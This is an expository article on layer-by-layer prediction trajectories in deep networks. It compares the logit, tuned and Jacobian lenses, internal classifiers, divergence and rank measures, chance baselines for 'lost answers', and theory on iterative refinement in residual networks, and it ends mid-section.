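# Do Deep Networks Refine an Answer Gradually or Revise It? Evidence from Layer-by-Layer Predictions

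## Intermediate predictions and how they are read

A deep neural network processes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, through a series of steps called layers. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Each earlier layer also produces numbers, which a researcher can turn into an answer with a suitable decoder. This answer is called an intermediate prediction. The sequence of intermediate predictions for one input, from the first layer to the last, is its prediction trajectory.

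Researchers study intermediate predictions partly to save computation. If the answer is already right halfway through, the network can stop early. The trajectory of predictions across layers also looks like a record of how the network reached its answer, but the evidence on how answers develop is mixed. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that trajectories in language models tend to converge smoothly on the final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that in a strong chess network, correct solutions often appear midway and are gone by the end. Both findings may be right, since they concern different networks. But the studies also used different decoders and measures, and either difference alone could produce such a contrast.

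### From layers to an answer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, which describes a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a language model. The model assigns each token a vector, meaning a long list of numbers, and its layers then modify that vector. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

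$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, and $F_l(h_l)$ is what the layer adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Part of $F_l$ is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, so $F_l$ also depends on their vectors, though the notation omits this. Many image networks also add each layer's output to a running total (the "Res" in ResNet stands for "residual"), while older designs such as VGG compute a new vector at each layer.

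Applying the equation again and again gives

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

so the final vector equals the vector at any earlier layer plus everything that later layers add. This sum is what makes it reasonable to decode a middle layer at all. It puts no limit on the later terms, however, which may be large and may point anywhere.

An output head turns the last vector into scores. In a language model the head normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product contains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

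$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged. After the words "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model assigns the highest probability to the token "Rome". An image classifier's head outputs one score per class, and the head of a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a game, outputs one score per move.

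### Three questions in one

To ask whether a network's answer improves smoothly with depth is to ask three things at once.

A researcher can test whether average performance rises with depth by decoding every layer on a large test set and plotting accuracy against depth. The curve averages over inputs, so it doesn't show how the prediction for any single input changes from layer to layer.

The predictions along a trajectory can be compared with that trajectory's own final output. If every layer brings the prediction somewhat closer to that output, the trajectory shows smooth refinement. If the answer stays unsettled until one or a few layers fix it permanently, the trajectory shows abrupt commitment. This comparison doesn't measure correctness, so a trajectory can show smooth refinement towards a wrong answer.

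A revision is any change in the leading answer between layers, for better or worse. A lost answer is a correct answer that leads at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Counting lost answers requires individual trajectories and the true answers, although the other comparison with the final output can be made without the true answers.

A network's predictions can converge smoothly even when it drops a correct answer. Suppose a network has to choose between A, which is right, and B, and its last three layers give A probabilities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. Each step brings the prediction closer to the final output, so this is smooth refinement. But the network also loses the right answer, because A leads at the first two of these layers and B leads at the last.

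### The logit lens

The simplest way to decode a middle layer is to feed it to the network's own output head. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this in 2020 under the name logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l))$$

The lens sets every later contribution $F_k$ in the sum above to zero. This is an ablation of all the remaining layers at once, meaning that they are removed to see what the rest of the network does without them. The lens has no parameters of its own and is not trained towards any target. This is its main attraction for studying revisions, and it is why Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to their chess network, whose layers normalise the stream in an unusual place.

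However, the output head is designed to read vectors in the format of the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that middle layers need not use this format, because the residual stream has no built-in coordinates and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. A middle layer can store a concept along any direction that works for the computation that follows. A nonsensical reading may therefore mean either that the network has not worked out an answer yet or that the answer is in the wrong coordinates for the output head.

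Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probability for each vocabulary item over a whole dataset and comparing the result with the same average for the final output. An unbiased lens would give matching averages, even if it erred on individual inputs. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, the KL divergence (defined below) between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ 75-fold in size, diverged by only 0.0068 bits, several hundred times less.

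Belrose and colleagues explain the objection in terms of betting. A rational agent's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction, because a bettor who knows the direction can profit from it. The predictions of a biased lens do drift this way, because certain tokens start with too much probability and lose it in later layers, whatever the text. The lens's trajectory is therefore a poor model of a belief that changes as evidence comes in.

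Bias in the lens can inflate the count of revisions. If the lens gives a token too much probability at layer 10 but not at layer 20, the leading answer changes on many inputs with no change in what the network has computed. When that token is the correct answer, the network appears to have had the answer and then lost it.

The lens's predictions were harder to interpret in some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open language models, the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. This is understandable because the residual stream starts out as little more than the identity of the current token, but it means that a "first guess" in such a trajectory may only repeat the input. In GPT-Neo, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended version that keeps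 the last transformer layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to translate each layer's vector into the final layer's format before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ changes coordinates, and the constant vector $b_l$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens somewhat arbitrarily sets to zero. Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$, which together form an affine map, a linear transformation plus a shift. Training keeps the network frozen and starts from the identity map, so the tuned lens initially matches the logit lens. It then adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the network's final output and the lens's prediction.

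This largely corrected the bias, and the readings came much closer to the final output at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the lens was not relying on irrelevant features. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected its readings. When they removed these directions from the network's activations, the network's output tended to change disproportionately. So the tuned lens reads features that the network uses, though it may not use them in the same way.

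The tuned lens is trained to match the network's final output. As Sandmann and colleagues point out, this objective penalises disagreement with the final output, which is what defines a lost answer. Suppose a pattern at layer 10 makes the logit lens favour A, but inputs with that pattern usually end at B. The map that minimises the loss sends the pattern to B. The tuned lens then shows B at layer 10, which is a good forecast of the final answer but hides the revision from A to B.

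A tuned lens applies the same affine map to every input at a given layer, so it can erase only revisions that follow a regular, linearly predictable pattern. Irregular revisions should still be visible. A lost answer that shows up even through a tuned lens is therefore fairly strong evidence of revision. Finding few lost answers is only weak evidence that few exist, because the lens may have erased the regular ones.

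Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this forecasting in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that require an unstated middle step. On one prompt, the network reaches "red" through the unstated step "Mars". With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments below layer 58, then showed "Mars" and later "red". Across six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered the known middle step less often than the logit lens, and on two sets it recovered almost nothing.

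Gurnee and colleagues' result for the first third of the network is an even stronger reason not to take a smooth curve at face value. The matrix $A_l$ was close to the identity there, and removing the constant $b_l$ nearly eliminated the difference between the two lenses. The tuned lens's advantage at those depths therefore came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input and in effect supplied the base rates of common tokens. An early layer can look closer to the final output because of this constant alone, without any progress on the particular input.

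*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests whether lens scores can identify the best layer for steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations to shift its behaviour. Steering works far better at some layers than at others, so the paper reports an exhaustive search over all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for the best layer in each of five families of tasks. The layer where the raw logit lens scored highest was the best, or nearly so, in four families. For the tuned lens, this was true only in geography. In analogies, the tuned lens scored highest at layer 21, where steering had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24, the best layer. The comparison favours the raw lens by construction, though, because steering acts on the output through the same directions that the raw lens reads. The raw lens, though untrained, can also be unfaithful,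 even near the end of the network. In a Qwen model, its geography score fell to 0.002 at layer 27, where the tuned lens scored 0.576.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces $A_l$ with a matrix that nobody fits to the output. They nudge the residual stream at layer $l$, mathematically speaking, and record how the final stream responds at the same and later positions in the text. Averaged over about a thousand passages, these responses form a matrix $J_l$, and the reading is

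$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the Jacobian lens was the best of the three lenses at recovering middle steps, and removing the directions it identified changed the output about twice as much on multi-step prompts. It was also the worst of the three at matching the final output through most of the network, which they regard as a virtue. The Jacobian lens therefore measures something somewhat different, namely which words a vector tends to make the model produce now or later, rather than which answer currently leads.

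### Internal classifiers

Image researchers have mostly taken a more direct route and trained a new classifier for each depth. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six of them to each of several standard image networks, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each consists of a pooling step, which shrinks the layer's output to a manageable size, and a single fully connected layer. If $F_m(x)$ is the output of layer $m$ for image $x$, and $C_i$ is the classifier attached there, the intermediate prediction is

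$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_j\, C_i^{(j)}(F_m(x))$$

that is, the class $j$ with the highest probability. Kaya and colleagues also gave the lost answer its formal definition: $\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{\text{final}}$, where $y$ is the correct label. They call this the destructive effect of "overthinking".

An internal classifier is trained on the correct labels, not to imitate the network's final output, so it avoids the tuned lens's main fault. But it can find answers that the network itself never forms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that, more generally, a layer can contain information that no later layer uses, including leftovers from earlier processing, and a trained classifier will still detect it. A flexible enough classifier can even score well by exploiting noise. To avoid this problem, Belrose and colleagues trained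 their lens on the network's output instead of labels.

In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, VGG-16 classified 58.6% of the Tiny ImageNet test images correctly, while an internal classifier at 90% depth, trained with the network frozen, got 59.3%. The last tenth of the network may spoil some correct answers, or the new classifier, which has its own weights, may use the same features slightly better. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Two classifiers trained from different starting weights on the same layer would also disagree on some images, and some of those disagreements would count as lost answers even though no layers separate the two classifiers. Training a second classifier independently on the last layer would show how many such disagreements to expect.

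Kaya and colleagues also trained some networks from scratch together with their internal classifiers, adding the classifiers' errors to the training loss. This makes the early classifiers much better, but it also changes the network, because its layers are now trained to support a prediction at every depth. Findings about such a network may not hold for an ordinary one.

### Measuring a trajectory

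Once every layer has a reading, there remains the choice of what to compute from it. Write $p_l$ for the distribution at layer $l$ and $p_L$ for the final output. The most common measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \parallel p_l) = \sum_i p_L(i)\,\log_2 \frac{p_L(i)}{p_l(i)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions coincide and grows as the layer gives less probability to answers that the final output favours. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the earlier case of A and B, the divergence falls from 0.28 to 0.07 to 0 bits, which does not show that the correct answer lost its lead along the way. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if a layer gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability in the final output.

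The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p_L + p_l)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p_L, p_l) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_l \parallel m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 bit. This makes it convenient for chess, where a layer may assign almost no probability to the move the network finally chooses, and Sandmann and colleagues use it there.

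Some measures discard the probabilities and keep only the order of the answers. Kendall's rank correlation goes through every pair of answers and checks whether the layer and the final output put them in the same order. With $n$ answers, $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ pairs in disagreement,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. Because $\tau$ weighs all pairs equally, changes at the top of the ranking barely affect it. In a position with 30 legal moves, and so 435 pairs, swapping the best two moves changes the network's choice but lowers $\tau$ only from 1 to 0.995. If a layer already ranks the right move first but orders the other 29 at random, $\tau$ averages about 0.07. A low correlation may therefore reflect large changes among moves that nobody would consider playing.

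*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, pairs KL divergence with a compromise between these approaches: the overlap between the top $k$ answers at a layer and the top $k$ at the end. With $k = 1$ this becomes a simple question of whether the leading answers match. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which they do not:

$$\text{flip}_l = \text{share of inputs with } \hat{y}_l \neq \hat{y}_L$$

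A flip may correct an error, introduce one, or replace one wrong answer with another. An answer that goes from A to B and back to A counts as a flip only at the layer where B leads, so the flip rate at other layers doesn't include it.

None of these measures involves the truth. For lost answers a researcher needs the current accuracy $a_l$, the share of inputs that layer $l$ gets right, and the cumulative accuracy $c_l$, the share that at least one layer up to $l$ gets right. Current accuracy can fall from one layer to the next; cumulative accuracy cannot. At the end of the network the share of lost answers is $c_L - a_L$. Many papers divide this by the error rate,

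$$\frac{c_L - a_L}{1 - a_L}$$

which gives the share of the network's errors that some earlier layer had answered correctly. The quotient sounds dramatic more readily than the difference does. If a network makes four errors in a hundred and an earlier layer had two of them right, it comes to 50%, while the lost answers make up 2% of all inputs.

### Nine puzzles

Consider a network with four layers and a test of nine puzzles.

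| Layer | Puzzles solved | Current solves | Cumulative solves | Solved earlier, now lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Each layer solves more puzzles than the one before it, but three puzzles solved at earlier layers are unsolved at the end. Each layer after the first gains two puzzles and loses one, and the curve of average performance shows only the net gain. A second network might solve puzzles 1 to 3, then 1 to 4, 1 to 5 and 1 to 6. Its totals would also be 3, 4, 5 and 6, but it would never lose a puzzle it had solved. The two networks would have identical plots of accuracy against depth.

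The first network's final layer fails on puzzles 1, 2 and 3, all of which earlier layers had solved. All of its errors were therefore avoidable in a sense, but only by someone who knew which layer to trust on each puzzle. Using layer 1's answer on every puzzle solves three, and using layer 4's solves six. The table gives no rule for solving all nine without already knowing the solutions. Cumulative accuracy therefore measures what a perfect selector could achieve and is not a capability of the network itself.

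### How often luck finds the answer

There is a worse problem with cumulative accuracy, which is that guessing raises it. If a question has $k$ options and a layer picks one at random, it is wrong with probability $1 - 1/k$. If $n$ layers pick independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

If ten layers each guessed independently and at random among four options, at least one would pick the correct answer with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%. A high cumulative accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy expected by chance.

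*RAEE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for stopping a language model early. The method looks up training examples similar to the new input, notes at which layers the model got those examples right, and stops at such a layer. As motivation, Huang and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer language model, and reported that these layers could correct 90.66% of the full model's errors on average. They present this as evidence that stopping early can serve as a "corrective mechanism", but the claim needs a comparison with a chance baseline, which they do not give.

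Six of the eight tasks had two answer options, such as "terrible" and "great" for a film review, one had five and one had six. If the 23 earlier layers had each guessed independently among those options, at least one would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time with two options, 99.4% with five and 98.5% with six. The reported figure is lower.

Real layers are not independent, since each receives the residual stream from the one before, so 23 layers amount to far fewer than 23 separate guesses. But a few are enough, since six independent guesses reach 91% averaged equally over the eight tasks, and four reach 94% on a two-option task.

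When there are only two options and the final answer is wrong, any earlier layer that gives a different answer is right, so it automatically counts as a correction. "An intermediate layer could have corrected this error" then means only that the leading answer changed at least once. The logit lens's bias adds to this problem, because Huang and colleagues apply the model's own output head to every layer. If one layer's prediction were "great" for every review and another's were always "terrible", the two would together correct every error without using any of the review's content. The full model also did poorly on some of these tasks, scoring 51.45% at telling subjective from objective sentences, where guessing would score about 50%.

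The best defence of the claim is that RAEE raised RoBERTa-Large's average score over the eight tasks from 54.05 to 63.41, which suggests that the middle layers do contain useful information. Another result suggests a different source for such gains. With Gemma-7B, a 28-layer model, RAEE scored 90.15% on the subjectivity task, against 48.05% for the full model, and it stopped after 0.51 layers on average. Half a layer of computation is unlikely to have determined whether a sentence is subjective, so the gain more likely came from the retrieved examples. If some layers always yield one label and others always yield the other, then choosing a layer that was right on similar examples amounts to copying those examples' label. In one case that Huang and colleagues print, RAEE retrieves twelve reviews similar to a film review, and all twelve have the same label as that review.

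So the 91% does not show that RoBERTa-Large's middle layers encode the correct answers that its last layer misses, though some of them may. A fair test would also measure how often some earlier layer gives the wrong answer on inputs that the full model answers correctly. If that share is also about 91%, the predictions switch between the two options from layer to layer without favoring the correct one. When a task has more than two options, a researcher can check whether the correct answer appears at intermediate layers more often than a particular wrong one, or score each input's trajectory against the correct answer to a different input.

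Chess puzzles are harder to solve by luck. With 30 legal moves and 15 readings before the final one, uniform guessing would still find a single correct move at least once 40% of the time. But Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the reading reproduces all of the player's moves in the winning line or reaches checkmate. For a line with two such moves and 30 choices at each, the chance falls below 2%. Layers' predictions are not uniform, though, and a reading that merely favours captures and checks will beat that figure, because the winning move in a tactical puzzle is often one or the other.

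## The theoretical case for gradual refinement

The architecture of a residual network allows it to reach the right answer by its middle layers and undo it in later ones. Theoretical work since 2016 gives reasons to expect training to discourage this. These reasons are good for the average case but much weaker for any single input.

### One estimate, improved several times

In the older picture of a deep network, each layer builds new features from the previous layer's, going from edges to shapes to objects. Deleting a layer should break such a network, because the next layer would receive features it was never trained on. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found this in a 15-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer reduced the network's accuracy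 to chance. They also deleted single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet, where a block is the few layers that together compute one addition to the residual stream. Most of these deletions made no noticeable difference.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed an explanation. An image ResNet consists of stages, which are runs of blocks whose outputs have the same dimensions. On their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the remaining blocks improve that estimate. Genuinely new features appear only between stages. If $a_i^k$ is feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is heading for, the estimates should be right on average over inputs $x$:

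$$\mathbb{E}_x[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next shows that what each block adds must average zero over the dataset, although it may be large on any one image.

Greff and colleagues checked the condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer ResNet. The mean error stayed close to zero in the first three stages, but in the fourth the blocks underestimated the final values. Within each stage, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, which they interpreted as convergence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the stage's last output stands in for $A_i$, the error is the sum of the additions still to come, and this sum has fewer terms after every block. Blocks that added independent random numbers with mean zero would also produce a mean error near zero and a shrinking spread.

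The paper also reproduces a visualisation from other researchers that gives more direct evidence, though for only one filter. In the first block of a stage, three of the nine image patches that activated the filter most strongly showed light sources and six showed shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. The filter had become more selective without switching to a different feature.

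If the blocks of a stage do similar work, perhaps they could share one set of weights. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, point out that a ResNet with shared weights is exactly a shallow recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They were interested in the brain because the relevant pathway of the primate visual cortex has about half a dozen areas, while ResNets have as many as 1,202 layers, and loops within each area might make up for the difference in depth. On CIFAR-10, their networks kept most of their accuracy when the blocks shared weights.

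### Many short paths

Veit and colleagues had a different explanation for their deletion results. Writing out two blocks in full gives

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big)$$

A signal can pass through each block of a ResNet or skip it, so $n$ blocks offer $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of the paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. Veit and colleagues compare the paths to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble's performance declines smoothly as networks are removed, and the ResNet's did too as blocks were deleted. With 10 of its 54 blocks deleted, about a thousandth of the paths remained and the error was around 20%, against 6% for the intact network. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error smoothly.

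Most of these paths run through about half the blocks, but the training signal fades roughly exponentially with path length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When Veit and colleagues retrained the network on a random 23 blocks at a time, so that it used only paths of roughly 5 to 17 blocks, its error was 5.96%, no worse than before. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42%, similar to the 6.61% and 6.37% of two 110-layer ResNets with as many parameters. But according to Littwin and Wolf's *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), the ensemble shifts towards deeper paths as training proceeds.

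Veit and colleagues acknowledge that they use "ensemble" loosely. The block $F_1$ receives a sum, and because $F_1$ is nonlinear, its output doesn't divide into one part per path. The paths therefore don't make separate predictions, as the members of an ordinary ensemble do. The deletion results also don't favour the ensemble view over that of Greff and colleagues, who expect the same outcome because the next block still receives the features it was trained on, only slightly less refined.

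### Expanding the loss around each layer

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) defines "refinement" precisely in terms of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ be the loss from feeding $h_j$ straight to the output head, which is the loss of the logit lens at layer $j$.

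The derivation starts with the last block. Since $h_L = h_{L-1} + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$, a Taylor expansion around $h_{L-1}$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})}{\partial h_{L-1}} + O(\|F_{L-1}\|^2)$$

The derivative is the gradient, a vector that records how fast the loss rises as each number in $h_{L-1}$ increases. The last term collects everything that depends on the square of the update or on higher powers. Expanding $\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})$ around $h_{L-2}$ in the same way, and so on back to layer $l$, gives

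$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} \left[ F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} + O(\|F_j\|^2) \right]$$

Training pushes the left side down, which it can do by making the dot products on the right negative. Each update then points at least partly against the gradient, so each block acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent, except that the step changes the activations for one input instead of the network's weights.

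Take a residual stream of just two numbers. Suppose the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), so that the loss rises with the first number and falls with the second, and the block adds (−0.5, 0.1). The dot product is

$$(0.4)(-0.5) + (-0.2)(0.1) = -0.22$$

and to first order the loss falls by 0.22. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, 0.447 and 0.510, gives a cosine of about −0.96. A cosine of −1 would mean that the update pointed straight down the slope.

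The neglected terms can reverse this result. If the loss curves upward equally in every direction, with second derivative $c$, the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\|F\|^2 = 0.13c$. With $c = 1$ the loss falls by only 0.09, and with $c = 2$ it rises by 0.04, even though the update points almost straight downhill. Halving the update with $c = 2$ makes the loss fall again, by 0.045. The argument therefore requires updates to be small as well as to point downhill.

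### Tests on CIFAR-10

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual architectures: the standard ResNet-110, with 54 blocks in three stages; a network of ten blocks that all operate at the same resolution; a network with three such groups, each followed by average pooling; and a wide ResNet with twelve blocks.

The average cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block in all four networks, and generally more negative in the later blocks. Even in the last blocks of ResNet-110, though, it was only around −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on the language model Pythia 6.9B and found a negative cosine at least 95% of the time in every layer, but its size never exceeded 0.05. The cosine between random vectors with as many dimensions would rarely fall below −0.0006, so the alignment is real. Still, at a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of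 the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The first-order argument does not explain the rest, which may carry information that later layers need.

What the test measures also depends on which gradient it uses. In the first two stages of ResNet-110, the activations have the wrong dimensions for the output head, so the gradient must be backpropagated through the later blocks. It therefore shows whether an update helps the full network's final output, rather than whether it improves a prediction read out early. In the last stage, where the head fits, Jastrzębski and colleagues attached it directly after each block, and the cosines were also negative.

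They next compared the length of each update with the length of the vector it modifies. In the two networks without extra convolutions between stages, the first blocks changed the representation most, by up to twice its original length, and later blocks changed it progressively less. Deleting the first block of either network ruined its performance, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. The difference between early and late blocks was smaller in ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet, probably because the convolutions between their stages build some of the new features. So refinement best describes the late blocks, while the early ones behave more as the older picture suggests.

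Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block within the last stage. To see which images accounted for the gains, Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at borderline examples, where a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The next block corrected a substantial share of them, but the loss increased on images that the network already classified correctly.

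The training loss fell steadily through the last five blocks, but the test loss rose after the last one. The descent that training encourages can therefore fail on new images in the final block. The rise need not mean that this block lost correct answers, because overall accuracy hardly changed. The predictions were also becoming more confident, and $-\ln p$ penalises confident mistakes heavily.

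Running the last block another 20 times, with its output scaled down, had a similar effect. The training loss fell further and the test loss rose. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images. Liao and Poggio's results suggest that the later blocks of each stage could share weights. Sharing them made ResNet-110 clearly worse until each block had its own normalisation settings. With those settings, the network had a test error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer ResNet with about as many parameters and 6.13% for the unshared ResNet-110, which had three times as many. The late blocks evidently do similar but not identical work.

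### What the expansion leaves open

Training minimizes the loss at the final layer and does not constrain the loss at earlier layers. A network whose loss is 2.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 0.3 at successive layers ends just as well as one whose loss is 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The expansion shows that a network can reach a low final loss by lowering the loss at each layer, and the experiments show that layers in ResNets mostly do lower it, but neither result rules out a layer that raises the loss.

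This loss is also an average over the training data. If a layer lowers the loss by 0.5 on nine examples and raises it by 1.5 on a tenth, the average still falls by 0.3, so training will favour the layer. The borderline images in ResNet-110 show a mild form of this trade-off.

Even on a single example, the leading answer can change while the loss falls. Suppose one layer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and its two rivals 0.35 and 0.25, and the next layer gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.80, as the theory predicts, but one rival overtakes the correct answer. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, not on how the remaining probability is divided between the rivals.

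### Composing, stepping or averaging

In language models, the small-update condition is hardest to meet in the first and last layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that later layers contribute less and less to the residual stream in most of the pretrained models it covers, but that the first few and the final layers contribute much more than those in between. The first-order argument is therefore least reliable just before the output.

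*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared three possibilities for what the middle layers do. The layers might compose, each building more abstract features from the previous ones. They might take small successive steps along a smooth path, with more layers allowing finer steps. Or each might make its own imperfect attempt at the same transformation, with the errors partly averaging out. The third idea comes from Veit and colleagues, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) had already suggested it to explain why language models still work when layers are deleted.

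Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410m turns the residual stream, over about two million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees and the middle layers by similar small amounts. This held for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Liu and colleagues reject composition for most layers on these grounds, since if layers composed, one would expect easy tokens to settle early and deeper models to add new kinds of processing. Neighbouring updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path. Even if the vector rotates evenly, the leading answer can still change abruptly when the vector crosses a boundary between two answers.

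Their second line of evidence is how loss depends on depth. They fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models to

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

where $m$ is the width of the model, $L$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data and $\mathcal{L}_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on it.

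If layers work by averaging, the loss should fall as $1/L$, an exponent of 1, where $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer contributes an independent error of size $1/L$, and the errors partly cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives $1/L$. If layers instead take small steps along a smooth path, each step's error is of order $1/L^2$, the sum is of order $1/L^{3/2}$, and the loss falls as $1/L^3$. Liu and colleagues confirmed both exponents in small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. But the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 while training was incomplete, and training was slowest when the target probabilities were sharply peaked. They set incomplete training aside because they are interested in fully trained models. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked, so small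 steps along a smooth path remain a possible alternative to averaging.

Why would layers average at all? Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, trace it to attention's ability to pick out the relevant tokens, which lets every layer attempt the whole task. In their simplified model the output is the mean of $L$ separate predictions, and the squared error is exactly

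$$\mathcal{R}_L = C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}$$

Here $A_L$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C_L$ is the part of the error that the layers share. If $C_L$ is 1 and $A_L$ is 9, the error is 9 with one layer and 2 with eight, but it never falls below 1 because adding layers reduces only the errors that differ between them. The simplified model keeps the context fixed and gives layers no way to build on each other's results, so it averages by design. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar scaling, but there is no clear theory of why.

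Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, present the strongest evidence that layers do build on each other. For two layers $i$ and $j$, they compute

$$U_{ij}(h) = F_j\big(h + F_i(h)\big) - F_j(h)$$

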